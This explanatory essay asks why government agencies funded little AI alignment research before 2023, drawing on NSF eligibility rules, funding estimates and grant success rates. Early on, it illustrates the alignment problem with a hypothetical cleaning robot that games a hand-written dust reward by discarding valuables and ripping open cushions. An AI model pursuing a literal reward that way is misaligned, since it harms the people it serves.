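# Why governments funded little AI alignment research before 2023: researchers' own choices or unreceptive agencies

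## How a government grant reaches a researcher, and how little reached alignment

AI alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Many of the people who do it want to prevent a catastrophe, such as humanity losing control of a system far more capable than today's. Until 2023 almost all of their funding was private, and government science agencies paid for very little. Most of the private money came from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to steer donations and careers to wherever they do the most good. The main one was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's money and publications, government funding overtook philanthropy only around 2023, as public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia,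 the United States and the EU entered the field.

People disagree about why the agencies were absent for so long, and part of the disagreement is over what counts as alignment research. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, illustrates the alignment problem with an engineer who trains a house-cleaning robot using a hand-written reward for removing dust. The robot may throw out valuables because they are dusty, or rip open a couch cushion to reach the dust inside, since the reward contains nothing about either. Alignment researchers look for ways to give the robot the right goal without anyone having to write that goal out by hand. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that ran the first open grant competition for AI safety in 2015, said similarly in its podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* that systems should pursue what their users intend rather than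 what somebody literally specified.

Adjacent safety research is work on the robustness, verification, interpretability or safe control of AI that helps alignment but isn't called alignment research. One example is studying whether a little noise in the input can reliably break a system. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, pointed to the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which worked on many such topics and never mentioned alignment.

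### Four conditions for a grant

Government research money follows a fairly standard route. An agency invites proposals, either through a solicitation, which is a published call on a stated topic, or through a standing programme that covers a broad field. A researcher writes a proposal as principal investigator, the person who leads the project and answers to the funder for it. The researcher normally applies through an institution the agency accepts as a recipient, usually a university. Outside experts then assess the proposal. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, calls this merit review and bases its awards on it.

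For an alignment researcher to end up with government money, four things had to go right.

| Condition | What it requires | Explanation that puts the failure here |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A solicitation or standing programme covers alignment research | Demand-side |
| Eligibility | The researcher holds a post from which the agency accepts applications | Supply-side |
| Application | The researcher decides that applying is worth the trouble | Supply-side |
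| Review | Outside experts rate the proposal highly enough for an award | Demand-side |

The supply-side explanation for low government funding is that few alignment researchers could apply for grants or wanted to. It implies that agencies would have funded more of them if more had held university posts and submitted proposals. The demand-side explanation is that agencies did not ask for alignment research or would have rejected it, so more applications would only have led to more rejections.

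The size of the funding shortfall doesn't show whether researchers' choices or unreceptive agencies caused it, because no money arrives if any one of the four conditions fails. If nobody applies, merit review leaves no record, and an outsider cannot tell whether a hostile panel rejected proposals or no panel met. Each condition therefore needs its own evidence.

The conditions also affect one another. A researcher who expects reviewers to dismiss catastrophic risk will not spend weeks on a proposal, so a problem caused by reviewers looks like a lack of applicants. Likewise, an agency that receives no proposals on a topic has little reason to write a solicitation for it. The lack of funding can therefore be attributed to researchers' own choices only where they had a fair chance of a grant and did not apply.

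NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program was at least one way around some of these obstacles. It supports about 2,000 master's and doctoral students a year and accepts about 16% of applicants. Students can apply without a faculty post or a call for proposals on alignment, so a few alignment researchers could have started their careers on public money without any agency having decided to fund the field.

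### The size of the shortfall

No agency kept a tally of alignment grants. The most useful estimate comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (Stephen McAleese, 2023), which draws on the grant databases of the main donors linked to effective altruism. It counts research meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI, especially existential risk, and excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market.

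McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants and itself receives money from Open Philanthropy, spent about $5 million. The FTX Future Fund promised about $32 million between February and August 2022, but its parent company went bankrupt that November and some of the money may never have been paid. McAleese also estimated the cost of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture by multiplying estimated headcounts by about twice the median salary. The result was roughly $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

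By comparison, McAleese's best guess for academic funding from outside the effective altruism donors was about $1 million a year. This covers safety research by academics whom those donors did not pay, such as a doctoral student on a government stipend. As a stand-in for government money, the figure is probably too high, because some of the funding could have come from universities or other foundations. McAleese kept it low because he was fairly sure that most of the academic groups he listed, at Cambridge, New York University, Berkeley, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Charles University in Prague, already relied on effective altruism money. In 2021, for instance, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley $11 million to last five years.

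NSF's annual budget at the time was about $8 billion, of which about $1 billion went to computer science. Even if NSF had supplied all of the $1 million McAleese estimated, alignment would have received 0.1% of the computer science money. Open Philanthropy alone was spending more than seventy times as much. In 2023, NSF opened a dedicated safety programme, and McAleese raised his academic total for that year to $11 million. He made no separate estimate for Britain, where the main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, had a budget of around £8 billion.

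His range for the academic figure is $220,000 to $64 million, and it is this wide mostly because the two bounds count different people, rather than because of poor measurement. The lower bound includes only academics who belong to the effective altruism movement. The upper bound adds everyone else at universities whose research contributes to safety. His best guess of $1 million is close to the lower bound.

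Earlier counts set much the same limits on what to include. Seb Farquhar's total of $9.09 million, published in 2018, left out people whose work on verification, auditing or transparency was "for other reasons". A later tally in the comments under McAleese's post lists NSF at $5 million out of a total of $189 million and gives no figure for academia, marking it only "Considered separately".

The $1 million figure is one person's guess, built from other guesses, so the exact number is unreliable. But even if it is too low by a factor of ten, academic funding from other sources would have been $10 million a year, about a seventh of what Open Philanthropy spent in 2022. Only a change in what counts as alignment can close the gap, and Leech argued for such a change.

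### Whether adjacent research closes the gap

Leech, then a doctoral student, thought the standard claim that fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on AI safety was misleading. In his view, some work on making AI more capable also makes present systems safer, since a system that noise can break is both a safety problem and a bad product. Some work on the safety of present systems will in turn carry over to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's. His clearest example was transparency research, a core part of six of the eleven alignment proposals in a then-recent summary by the researcher Evan Hubinger. Academia is so large that even a small fraction of it might match the whole dedicated field.

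To put numbers on this he estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and then filtered them. The safety-relevant share of academic AI, which he called SR, is

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, S the share that goes into short-term safety, CS the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety. Multiplying SR by the size of the field gives a headcount. Leech then cut the result by 80%, on the assumption that a unit of adjacent work is worth a fifth of a unit of direct work.

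In an invented example, 90% of academic AI is capabilities work, 5% is short-term safety, and both overlaps are 10%. SR is then 0.009 plus 0.005, or 1.4%. That share of 84,000 people is about 1,180 researchers, equivalent to about 235 direct ones after the discount. For comparison, Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, since late 2018, and knew 37 of them to be full-time. If the dedicated field has about 100 people, academia's discounted contribution equals it when SR reaches 0.6%.

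That threshold is very low, which makes the argument hard to dismiss. Leech also left out industry, every other academic discipline and the best-known university safety centres, all of which would have raised his total. He wrote that he had high confidence in a notable contribution but low confidence in the particular estimates, and that readers should not trust the averages his model produced. He also counted people, not dollars, so his result supports a claim about public money only if we assume that governments paid for a good part of those academics' research.

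Most of the replies were about the discount. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, gave Leech's view of the relative contributions about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought that alignment "probably requires really focused attention", and that people trying to solve some other problem will seldom help with the core ones. He estimated that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work by value. With the invented figures above, that split implies a discount of about 96% instead of 80%. He also noted that Leech had found nine relevant academic contributions over two decades, but had named two from the dedicated field in a single year that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only ones he had happened across.

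Another commenter explained why the transfer might fail for formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification. Nobody has a formal specification for "doesn't manipulate us", so the method can't be applied to that problem until alignment researchers supply one. A third, who was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics, thought that more than 90% of work on explaining AI models did very little to show how they function inside. Vojta Kovařík considered how much is lost when a researcher works on a relevant topic without having the risk in mind, and could imagine a loss of 10% or of 98%. At 98%, academia would need an SR of about 6% to draw level, ten times the earlier threshold.

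Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, accepted the central point but doubted that it changed much, since nearly every neglected problem has a big neighbouring field that helps it a little. One commenter compared the point to saying that animal welfare is not neglected because universities employ so many people who study animals.

Leech's own later verdict was that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems about right for research effort. For money, there is firmer evidence than his guesses, at least in the United States. In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, examined NSF's computer science grants for 2018 to 2022. Its analysts drew a random 100 from close to 1,000 abstracts a year and sorted them by hand, looking for work on interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy. They estimated that 10 to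 15% of NSF's annual AI funding went to these areas together, with robustness receiving the most.

To match Open Philanthropy's $73 million at those rates, NSF would have needed to spend about $490 million to $730 million a year on AI, which is half to three-quarters of its computer science budget. But even $300 million of AI grants would have put $30 million to $45 million into these areas, though some of that (the fairness and privacy part) falls outside adjacent safety research as defined here. So under the wider definition, public money was no longer negligible. It may have come close to what private donors were giving, and possibly exceeded it in the earlier years, since McAleese puts giving by effective altruism donors at about $40 million for 2019.

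Alignment research here means work done to make advanced AI pursue its designers' goals, including work motivated by catastrophic risk. Adjacent safety research is counted separately. This narrow definition is better for asking why alignment went unfunded, because robustness grants went to people who mostly had other aims, and those grants don't explain why people who did have alignment in mind received almost nothing.

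The adjacent column still matters in choosing between the two explanations. Where agencies funded robustness and interpretability, that kind of work was clearly in scope and able to pass review. An alignment researcher with a suitable post might therefore have obtained public money by proposing a robustness project that also served alignment. If many could have done so, the demand-side explanation, that agencies were unreceptive, loses much of its force. That explanation remains strong if their problems did not fit under those headings, as Shlegeris's reply suggests for the core ones.

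## Whether alignment researchers were eligible to apply

To get public funding for a robustness project, an alignment researcher first had to be eligible to apply. At NSF, this almost always meant working for a suitable employer, because the employer submits the proposal and is legally responsible for spending the money as agreed.

The October 2021 edition of NSF's proposal guide, which was still in force at the end of 2022, set out who could apply (NSF, 2021). The table shows the categories that matter for alignment. NSF could narrow them in a particular solicitation and could also make exceptions for individuals.

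| Where the researcher worked | NSF's rule in October 2021 | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| US university | The university applies on behalf of its faculty | Berkeley, MIT, New York University |
| US non-profit | May apply if it is directly associated with research or education | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Redwood Research |
| US company | May apply; NSF especially welcomes joint projects with universities | Anthropic |
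| No institution | Not eligible unless a solicitation allows it | Independent researchers living on private grants |
| Institution abroad | Rarely receives money directly | Oxford, Cambridge, Charles University in Prague |

### Independent researchers, students and institutes abroad

NSF later excluded people without an institution, but in its guide for 2016 it still said that a scientist working alone in the United States "may be eligible". The scientist had to have shown the ability to do the project, have access to any facilities it needed and agree to financial arrangements that satisfied NSF's grants division. Only people with no employer or affiliation could apply this way, so someone at a small institute could not use it to avoid the institute's paperwork.

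A year later the agency was discouraging such applications. In *Significant Changes and Clarifications to the PAPPG* (2017), a list of amendments to the guide, NSF said that individuals rarely received direct funding. Every recipient had to show that it could comply with 2 CFR 200, the federal rules on administration, costs and audits. By October 2021 individuals were "not eligible", with exceptions for programmes such as NSF's postdoctoral fellowships.

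NSF strongly encouraged independent researchers to affiliate with an organisation that could meet the federal rules. A university or charity would then have had to take on the compliance work for one outsider's project. Overhead, the part of a grant that pays for the host's general costs, would have covered some of the expense, but the host still needed a reason to agree. This was close to a complete bar for independent alignment researchers from 2017 onwards, whereas in 2015 and 2016 they could at least have asked to apply.

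NSF did not encourage graduate students to submit research proposals and told them to work as research assistants to faculty members instead. Some divisions accepted proposals for dissertation grants, but a professor had to submit them. So apart from the Graduate Research Fellowship, a student who wanted NSF money for alignment work needed a professor who held a grant and tolerated the topic.

NSF would consider a joint project between a foreign institute and an American partner if the request covered only the American part. By 2021 a proposer who wanted to pay a foreign partner from the NSF budget had to explain why the partner could not get money at home and why no American organisation could do the job as well. The partner also had to offer something NSF could not easily find in the United States, such as unusual expertise or a training opportunity. In practice, these rules shut the institutes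 in Oxford, Cambridge and Prague out of NSF. They did not affect the institutes' chances with British, Czech or European funders, which have their own eligibility rules.

### The tenure-track rule for early-career awards

Researchers employed by American universities could apply to most NSF programmes, but the best-known one for young academics, the *Faculty Early Career Development Program (CAREER)*, had stricter eligibility rules. CAREER makes about 500 awards a year across all the sciences NSF supports. Under the rules issued for the 2020 competition, an award in computer science was worth at least $400,000 over five years.

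Applicants had to hold a doctorate and at least a half-time position as an assistant professor, on the tenure track or equivalent, and could not yet have tenure. Adjunct faculty could not apply, nor could associate professors, even those without tenure. NSF stated in capital letters that it would grant no exemptions. The solicitation for the July 2022 deadline kept the minimum appointment requirement.

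Non-profit laboratories, possibly including places like MIRI, could submit CAREER proposals too, but only for researchers whose jobs counted as equivalent to tenure-track ones. For this, NSF required a continuing appointment expected to last the five years of the grant, substantial responsibilities in both research and education, and a project that fit the researcher's job and the mission of the department or organisation. The head of department confirmed that fit in a letter. An institute that employed researchers full-time and taught no students would have struggled with the education requirement.

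The CAREER rule normally excluded postdoctoral researchers and staff scientists at university centres, as well as people outside universities. Many researchers decide whether to stay in academia in the first years after their doctorate.

### Non-profits that could apply on paper

American non-profits faced no such formal bar to ordinary NSF grants. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the dedicated safety programme that NSF launched in 2023, was open only to US universities and US non-profit research organisations. MIRI and Redwood Research, two Californian organisations working on AI risk, were thus in a category that NSF accepted throughout, though they faced practical obstacles.

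NSF ran extra checks on organisations that were new to it or had held no NSF award in the previous five years, including on their accounting, according to its *Prospective New Awardee Guide* (2017). It generally asked for audited financial statements for the last two years, or unaudited ones together with tax returns. The organisation's accounts had to identify each federal award separately, back up spending with invoices or similar documents and compare it with the budget. The organisation also needed written procedures for deciding which costs the government would allow. NSF could decline a proposal if this information was missing or inadequate. According to NSF's more recent *Information for First-Time Awardees*, a recipient also needs a timekeeping system that can certify the hours staff spend on federal work.

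The process was also slow. NSF told applicants to allow up to six months for review and processing, and said that organisations without a recent award might wait longer. It estimated that applicants spent an average of 120 hours, about three working weeks, supplying the information it requested.

These demands were a nuisance for a small institute, but many small organisations met them. NSF was funding about 2,000 institutions in 2017, including school systems and businesses. MIRI had existed since 2000, and Open Philanthropy recorded in its 2016 assessment that MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 and held at least $2.4 million in reserve. MIRI had accounts to show and could have paid someone to keep them in the form the government wanted. Redwood was in a weaker position because it started in 2021 and could not have produced two full years of accounts before 2023. NSF staff had some discretion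 over what evidence to accept, but they examined new organisations more closely than others.

MIRI's publication record was probably a bigger problem. NSF expects a proposal to present the qualifications of the investigator and the organisation, and an academic panel will look for published papers. MIRI had few that such a panel would recognise. When Open Philanthropy considered a large grant to MIRI in 2016, MIRI submitted five of its best results from the previous 18 months. One had appeared at a conference on theorem proving, two were completed papers, one was an unpublished draft, and one had not been written up, so MIRI staff presented it in person.

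Open Philanthropy then organised a process much like merit review. Two of its four technical advisers read each of the four papers. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, and held a day-long meeting to discuss the results. The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the theorem-proving paper a notable exception. Open Philanthropy judged the total output to be about what one might expect from a bright graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000 instead.

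This review probably understated MIRI's abilities. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, and MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Its topics also fell between academic subfields, so few people had the background to judge them. But an NSF panel would have had the same difficulty, with less time and less sympathy for the goal. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to attract less money from traditional sources than most other research it could support, and gave this as a reason for funding MIRI. In 2017 it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, roughly two-thirds of what MIRI had expected to spend in 2016.

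MIRI was eligible, but it would probably have had a poor chance at review. This partly supports the supply-side explanation, because MIRI had chosen an unusual research agenda and seldom published in the usual places. It also partly supports the demand-side explanation, because the agency probably had no panel qualified to judge that agenda.

A non-profit could apply more easily by joining someone else's proposal. NSF accepted collaborative proposals from several organisations, and a university could pass part of a grant to a partner as a subaward. A non-profit with a subaward still had to track its spending, but the university dealt with NSF. The non-profit needed to find a professor who wanted to work with it.

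### How many alignment researchers were professors

In 2016, few staff at organisations focused on AI risk seem to have had substantial experience in mainstream AI research. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, saw "fairly little intersection" between the two groups. He wrote this in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explained why the foundation would make AI risk a priority. He also noted that a few organisations focused on the problem, most with ties to effective altruism. He gave no figures, but his impression was an informed one because his team had worked to map the field's researchers, funders and institutions.

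The number of professors working on alignment depends on whom one counts. A strict count would include only people who held a university post at assistant professor level or above, or the equivalent elsewhere, and who publicly treated alignment or catastrophic risk from AI as a main subject of their research. It would exclude professors who studied robustness or verification for other reasons, and those who only signed open letters or advised an institute.

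About four researchers met that rule in 2016. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan were at Berkeley, Roman Yampolskiy was at the University of Louisville and the philosopher Nick Bostrom was at Oxford. Jacob Steinhardt joined the Berkeley faculty in 2019. Dylan Hadfield-Menell went to MIT and David Krueger to Cambridge in 2021, and Sam Bowman at New York University turned to alignment towards the end of the period. That makes about eight by the end of 2022, six of them in the United States. A looser rule that included professors who co-wrote alignment papers alongside a different main programme, such as Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley and Scott Niekum, then at the University of Texas at Austin, might bring the total to a dozen or somewhat more. These figures are rough, since someone else making the same list would add or drop a few names.

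Leech's count of Alignment Forum authors suggests a dedicated field of about a hundred people in 2020. Five of the professors above held their posts by then, making up about one in twenty of the field. The rest were company employees, non-profit staff, students, postdoctoral researchers and independent researchers. Of these, only some of the non-profit and company staff could normally lead an NSF grant.

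The small number of professors limited how much money NSF could have given to alignment in any one year. A CAREER award of the minimum size comes to $80,000 a year. If each of the six American professors had held three grants of that size at once, the total would have been

6 × 3 × $80,000 = $1.44 million a year,

or about 2% of the $73 million that McAleese estimated Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2022. With twelve professors it would have been about $2.9 million. Some grants are much larger than this, and a big research centre would change the sum. Still, a friendly panel reviewing proposals from the people who existed in 2022 would have spent a few million dollars a year, unless professors from neighbouring fields had also applied.

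Karnofsky reported that "many strong academics" had applied to FLI's 2015 grant competition, which Open Philanthropy co-funded. Most of them were presumably not on any list of alignment professors. The number of eligible researchers was therefore small only as long as nobody was offering money for the topic, so a count of the people already committed to it understates how many could have applied.

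### Whether a post was enough

The professors who worked on alignment are the best test of the eligibility explanation. If alignment researchers went without government money mainly because they lacked university posts, these professors should have been able to get it, and the acknowledgements in their papers suggest that they could.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, is one of the best-known alignment papers from a university. It describes a game in which a human and a robot are both scored by the human's preferences but only the human knows them, so the robot has a reason to learn them. The four thanked FLI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, both privately funded, and also thanked DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, for support under a programme on scientific discovery. Hadfield-Menell,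 then a doctoral student, held an NSF Graduate Research Fellowship.

The same group and another co-author published *Inverse Reward Design* in 2017. They proposed that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and be cautious in unfamiliar ones. Their funding again came from both private sources (Open Philanthropy and FLI) and government ones (the US Air Force's basic research office and Hadfield-Menell's NSF fellowship).

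In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Daniel Brown, Jordan Schneider, Dragan and Niekum asked how a person could check, with only a few questions, whether a robot's values match their own. The paper acknowledged grants from NSF and military research offices to Niekum's laboratory in Texas.

All three papers had some federal funding, so the government did support some academic alignment research. Dragan also won a CAREER award for work on robots that coordinate with people. Estimates that count only grants with "alignment" or "AI safety" in the title will miss this kind of support.

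These acknowledgements show that a professor with a successful programme in robotics or machine learning could also put students on alignment, but they are not evidence that agencies were willing to fund it. An NSF fellowship supports a promising student on whatever topic the student chooses. DARPA was paying for a programme on scientific discovery, and Niekum's grants supported a robotics laboratory. None of the acknowledgements shows that a review panel approved a proposal about alignment.

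The sample is also narrow. Dragan is an author of all three papers, so they come from one circle of collaborators. Berkeley and Texas have strong departments whose professors win grants for many kinds of work. Published papers also wouldn't reveal professors who proposed an alignment project, were rejected and gave up.

Bostrom's case is different, because his subject was catastrophic risk itself. The European Research Council, which funds basic research for the EU, awarded him a grant for senior researchers while he was director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The project was about ethical decisions on catastrophic threats under uncertainty. It was philosophy, not technical alignment research, but Bostrom was the author of *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on losing control of AI, and the council's reviewers almost certainly noticed the connection. So at least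 one European agency was willing to fund research on catastrophic risk by an established professor at a leading university. One award to someone that prominent is weak evidence about what a less famous applicant could have expected, or about American agencies.

### When a missing post was not a choice

Alignment researchers worked in places from which they could not apply, so their lack of faculty posts looks like a supply-side problem for which agencies can hardly be blamed. But some may have worked outside universities because neither departments nor agencies supported the subject, in which case low demand made them ineligible.

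Karnofsky thought something like this was happening. He wanted top AI researchers to take the lead on potential risks, but felt that their fields "culturally and institutionally" gave them little incentive to do so. A young researcher would have noticed the same lack of incentive. Assistant professors need grants to pay students and papers to get tenure, so a department has reason to be wary of hiring someone whose topic yields neither. A researcher who expects this will choose a company or a non-profit, and will then be unable to submit the proposals that might have changed the department's mind. The CAREER rules made applicants depend on their departments, since NSF would consider only projects that fit the department's mission.

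The safety community, the network of researchers, donors and forum writers concerned with catastrophic AI risk, may have contributed to universities' coldness toward alignment research. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI, one of the subject's first advocates, had often written about alignment in ways that made mainstream researchers more dismissive of it, or afraid to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI.

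The hires of 2019 and 2021 are evidence against a strong version of the reverse-causation argument. Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge all appointed people known for their interest in alignment before NSF had a programme for it, so the lack of a dedicated government programme did not keep the subject out of universities. But these hires were few and late. Hadfield-Menell, for example, could have entered at most two CAREER competitions as an MIT professor before 2023. By then he had also spent years in a Berkeley group that had both private safety money and federal support.

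Nobody knows how many researchers wanted an academic post in alignment and failed to get one, so it is unclear how much of the gap in eligibility was a choice. Faculty searches leave no public record of unsuccessful applicants or of people who never applied. It seems likely that some researchers chose to work outside academia and others lacked the opportunity to work on alignment within it. MIRI had the money to pursue its own agenda outside academia and did so, while some of the academics who applied to FLI would presumably have worked on alignment earlier if anyone had funded it.

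## Whether private money was easier to get

A government grant proposal takes weeks to write, so an eligible alignment researcher who could get similar money from a donor with less effort may never have applied. If enough researchers chose the donor, private money replaced government money that agencies would have been willing to pay out. This would support the view that researchers' own choices kept government funding low.

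A researcher weighing two funders will compare the chance of an award, its size, the freedom it gives and the time it takes to apply. Three of these fit a simple formula:

expected money per hour of applying = (p × A) / h

where p is the chance of an award, A is the money that reaches the project after overhead, and h is the number of hours spent applying. Freedom doesn't fit the formula, and neither does the wait for a decision, but either can settle the matter for someone with rent to pay.

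### The terms on each side

| Funder | Typical award | Success rate | Wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Median AI safety grant about $265,000 | No figure available | No average available |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Median about $23,000 | 19% and 54% in two 2021 rounds, counted differently | No average available |
| FTX Future Fund, open call of 2022 | Mostly $50,000 to $500,000 | 4% | Under four months for the first 69 grants |
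| NSF, computer science | Median $167,000 a year for about three years | 24% in 2021 | Within six months for 65% of proposals, across all of NSF |

The NSF row comes from NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023). In fiscal year 2021, its computer science directorate funded 1,739 of the 7,247 proposals it decided on. The success rate had been between 21% and 25% every year since 2012. Research awards across the agency lasted 3.1 years on average, so a typical computer science award totaled about $518,000. That is almost twice Open Philanthropy's median and more than twenty times the Long-Term Future Fund's.

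The two success rates for the Long-Term Future Fund are hard to compare because only one includes "desk rejections", the applications rejected without a full evaluation. The fund usually desk-rejects projects with no connection to the long-term future, such as animal shelters. Asya Bergal (2021), the fund's chair, wrote in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* that it had desk-rejected 33 of the 129 applications in its spring round. The 19% success rate for that round covers all 129 applications. Without the desk rejections, it is about 26%. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, leaves them out of the 54% it reports for the second half of the year. On the same basis, an applicant's chances roughly doubled within 2021. If the fund desk-rejected the same share of applications in both rounds, it accepted about 40% of everything it received in the later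 one.

The FTX Future Fund funded about 4% of the applications to its open call, a much lower rate than NSF's, but applicants whose projects fell squarely within its areas of interest, which included AI, did much better. The call drew more than 1,700 applications on everything from pandemics to economic growth. The Future Fund (2022) reported that its first reviewers thought 20% of these deserved fairly close consideration, and that it funded 18% of that group.

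In 2021, NSF as a whole funded 20% of proposals from people who had never led an NSF grant and 30% of proposals from people who had. But applicants can try again, and 43% of those who submitted at least one research proposal between 2019 and 2021 won an award in that period.

So until late 2021 the odds were not clearly better with private funders, but applying to them took much less work. NSF allowed 15 pages for the project description and also required a budget, biographical sketches, a data management plan and other documents. NSF estimated that a proposal took 120 hours, and studies of grant writing have found about that much or more. Ted von Hippel and Courtney von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed American astronomers and psychologists and found that a principal investigator spent 116 hours on an average proposal, and co-investigators another 55. Danielle Herbert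 and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, found that a proposal to Australia's main medical research funder took about 34 working days on average, counting everyone who worked on it. Nobody seems to have measured the time spent on applications to private funders, but they asked for much less. The Future Fund gave applicants three weeks from the announcement to the deadline and wanted the process to be quick and easy.

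NSF was also slow, and it became slower. It decided 78% of proposals within six months in 2012 and 65% in 2021. The American Geosciences Institute calculated that decisions in NSF's geosciences directorate took between 6.5 and 7.9 months on average, though computer science may have been faster or slower. The Future Fund also gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, their own budgets for projects they found, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. In one case a regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity full-time. The fund approved the grant within a day, before he had to answer a law firm's offer. The Long-Term Future Fund ran fixed rounds until mid-2021, when it began taking applications at any time (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*).

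Donors also gave recipients more freedom. NSF pays for a defined project, and many of its grants release money annually, subject to progress reports. Open Philanthropy gave organisations such as the Alignment Research Center general support, which they could spend as they saw fit. Bergal said the Long-Term Future Fund's managers sometimes funded work they were less excited about because they wanted to support the applicant's career. The Future Fund gave one person $42,600 for a salary and computing time for alignment research, and gave more than 20 university students between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. NSF had fellowships for students, but no comparable grant for a person who wanted six months to change fields.

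### What an hour of applying was worth

The formula gives very different results for an independent researcher and an assistant professor. The example below uses published figures where they exist and invented ones elsewhere.

If a university charges 55% of a project's direct costs as overhead, which is in the usual range for a large American research university, the typical $518,000 NSF award leaves the project about $334,000 ($518,000 / 1.55). If overhead is 10%, the median Open Philanthropy grant of $265,000 leaves about $241,000. The assumed time for an application is 40 hours at Open Philanthropy and 10 at the Long-Term Future Fund, compared with an estimated 120 at NSF.

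An independent researcher must first find an institution willing to submit the proposal to NSF. Suppose the search takes 80 hours and succeeds one time in four, and the researcher spends 120 hours writing the proposal only after finding an institution. The expected time is 80 + (0.25 × 120) = 110 hours. If NSF funds 20% of newcomers' proposals, the chance of an award is 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%.

| Applicant | Funder | Chance of award | Money for the project | Hours | Expected money per hour |
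|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | Long-Term Future Fund | 19% | $23,000 | 10 | $437 |
| Independent researcher | NSF, through a host | 5% | $334,000 | 110 | $152 |
| Assistant professor | Open Philanthropy | 20% (assumed) | $241,000 | 40 | $1,205 |
| Assistant professor | NSF | 20% | $334,000 | 120 | $557 |

In this example, the private fund is almost three times better for the independent researcher, even though the example uses the fund's worse round and a generous estimate of the chance of finding a host. Counting the waiting time widens the gap. An NSF grant would also have done little to cover living costs for someone without a university salary. NSF reported that successful proposals in 2021 budgeted an average of only 0.6 months of salary for each principal investigator. Universities pay professors most of their salaries, so NSF grants mainly pay for students, postdoctoral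 researchers and equipment.

The comparison is closer for the professor, and it depends on a made-up success rate. Open Philanthropy comes out ahead of NSF only if the professor's chance of getting an award from Open Philanthropy is above about 9%. A professor the foundation had invited to apply probably had better odds than that, and one with no ties to the safety community perhaps had worse.

Many researchers were too pessimistic about their odds at NSF. In NSF surveys, a majority of principal investigators thought it funded 10% of proposals or fewer, when the historical figure was about 22%. At 10%, the professor's expected return from NSF falls to $278 an hour. If alignment researchers shared this belief, some of them stayed away for a reason unrelated to hostile reviewers. But if they thought panels would dislike their subject, they could reasonably have expected worse odds than the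 average applicant, so it is hard to say how mistaken they were.

A researcher may still apply to NSF even if private funding offers a better return per hour. In the example, applying to both takes the professor 160 hours, about 8% of a 2,000-hour working year. Each hour spent on the NSF proposal still brings the laboratory an expected $557, far more than the hour costs in salary. A professor who could use another student therefore has reason to write that proposal, even after winning a private grant. An independent researcher whose living costs are covered for a year has much less reason to look for a host university. Private grants should thus have been more likely to replace NSF applications among independent researchers, most of whom NSF would have turned away anyway, than among professors.

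### Why professors still wanted federal grants

Tenure decisions also gave university researchers a reason to seek federal money. Tenure committees commonly treat a federal grant, particularly a CAREER award, as evidence that experts elsewhere rate the candidate's work highly. Money from a foundation with an unusual cause is less persuasive, especially if few people in the department have heard of the foundation.

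Universities also earn more from federal grants. If a university charges 55% overhead on project costs, a grant totaling $500,000 gives the university about $177,000 and the project $323,000. If a donor allows only 10%, the university gets $45,000 and the project $455,000. A professor who thinks only of the research should prefer the donor's money, but the university would prefer the federal grant, and it decides who gets tenure, laboratory space and time off from teaching. Some private funders limited overhead, as FLI did in its 2015 competition. The difference in practice is smaller than in this example, because federal rules exclude items such as student tuition and large equipment from the costs on which universities charge overhead.

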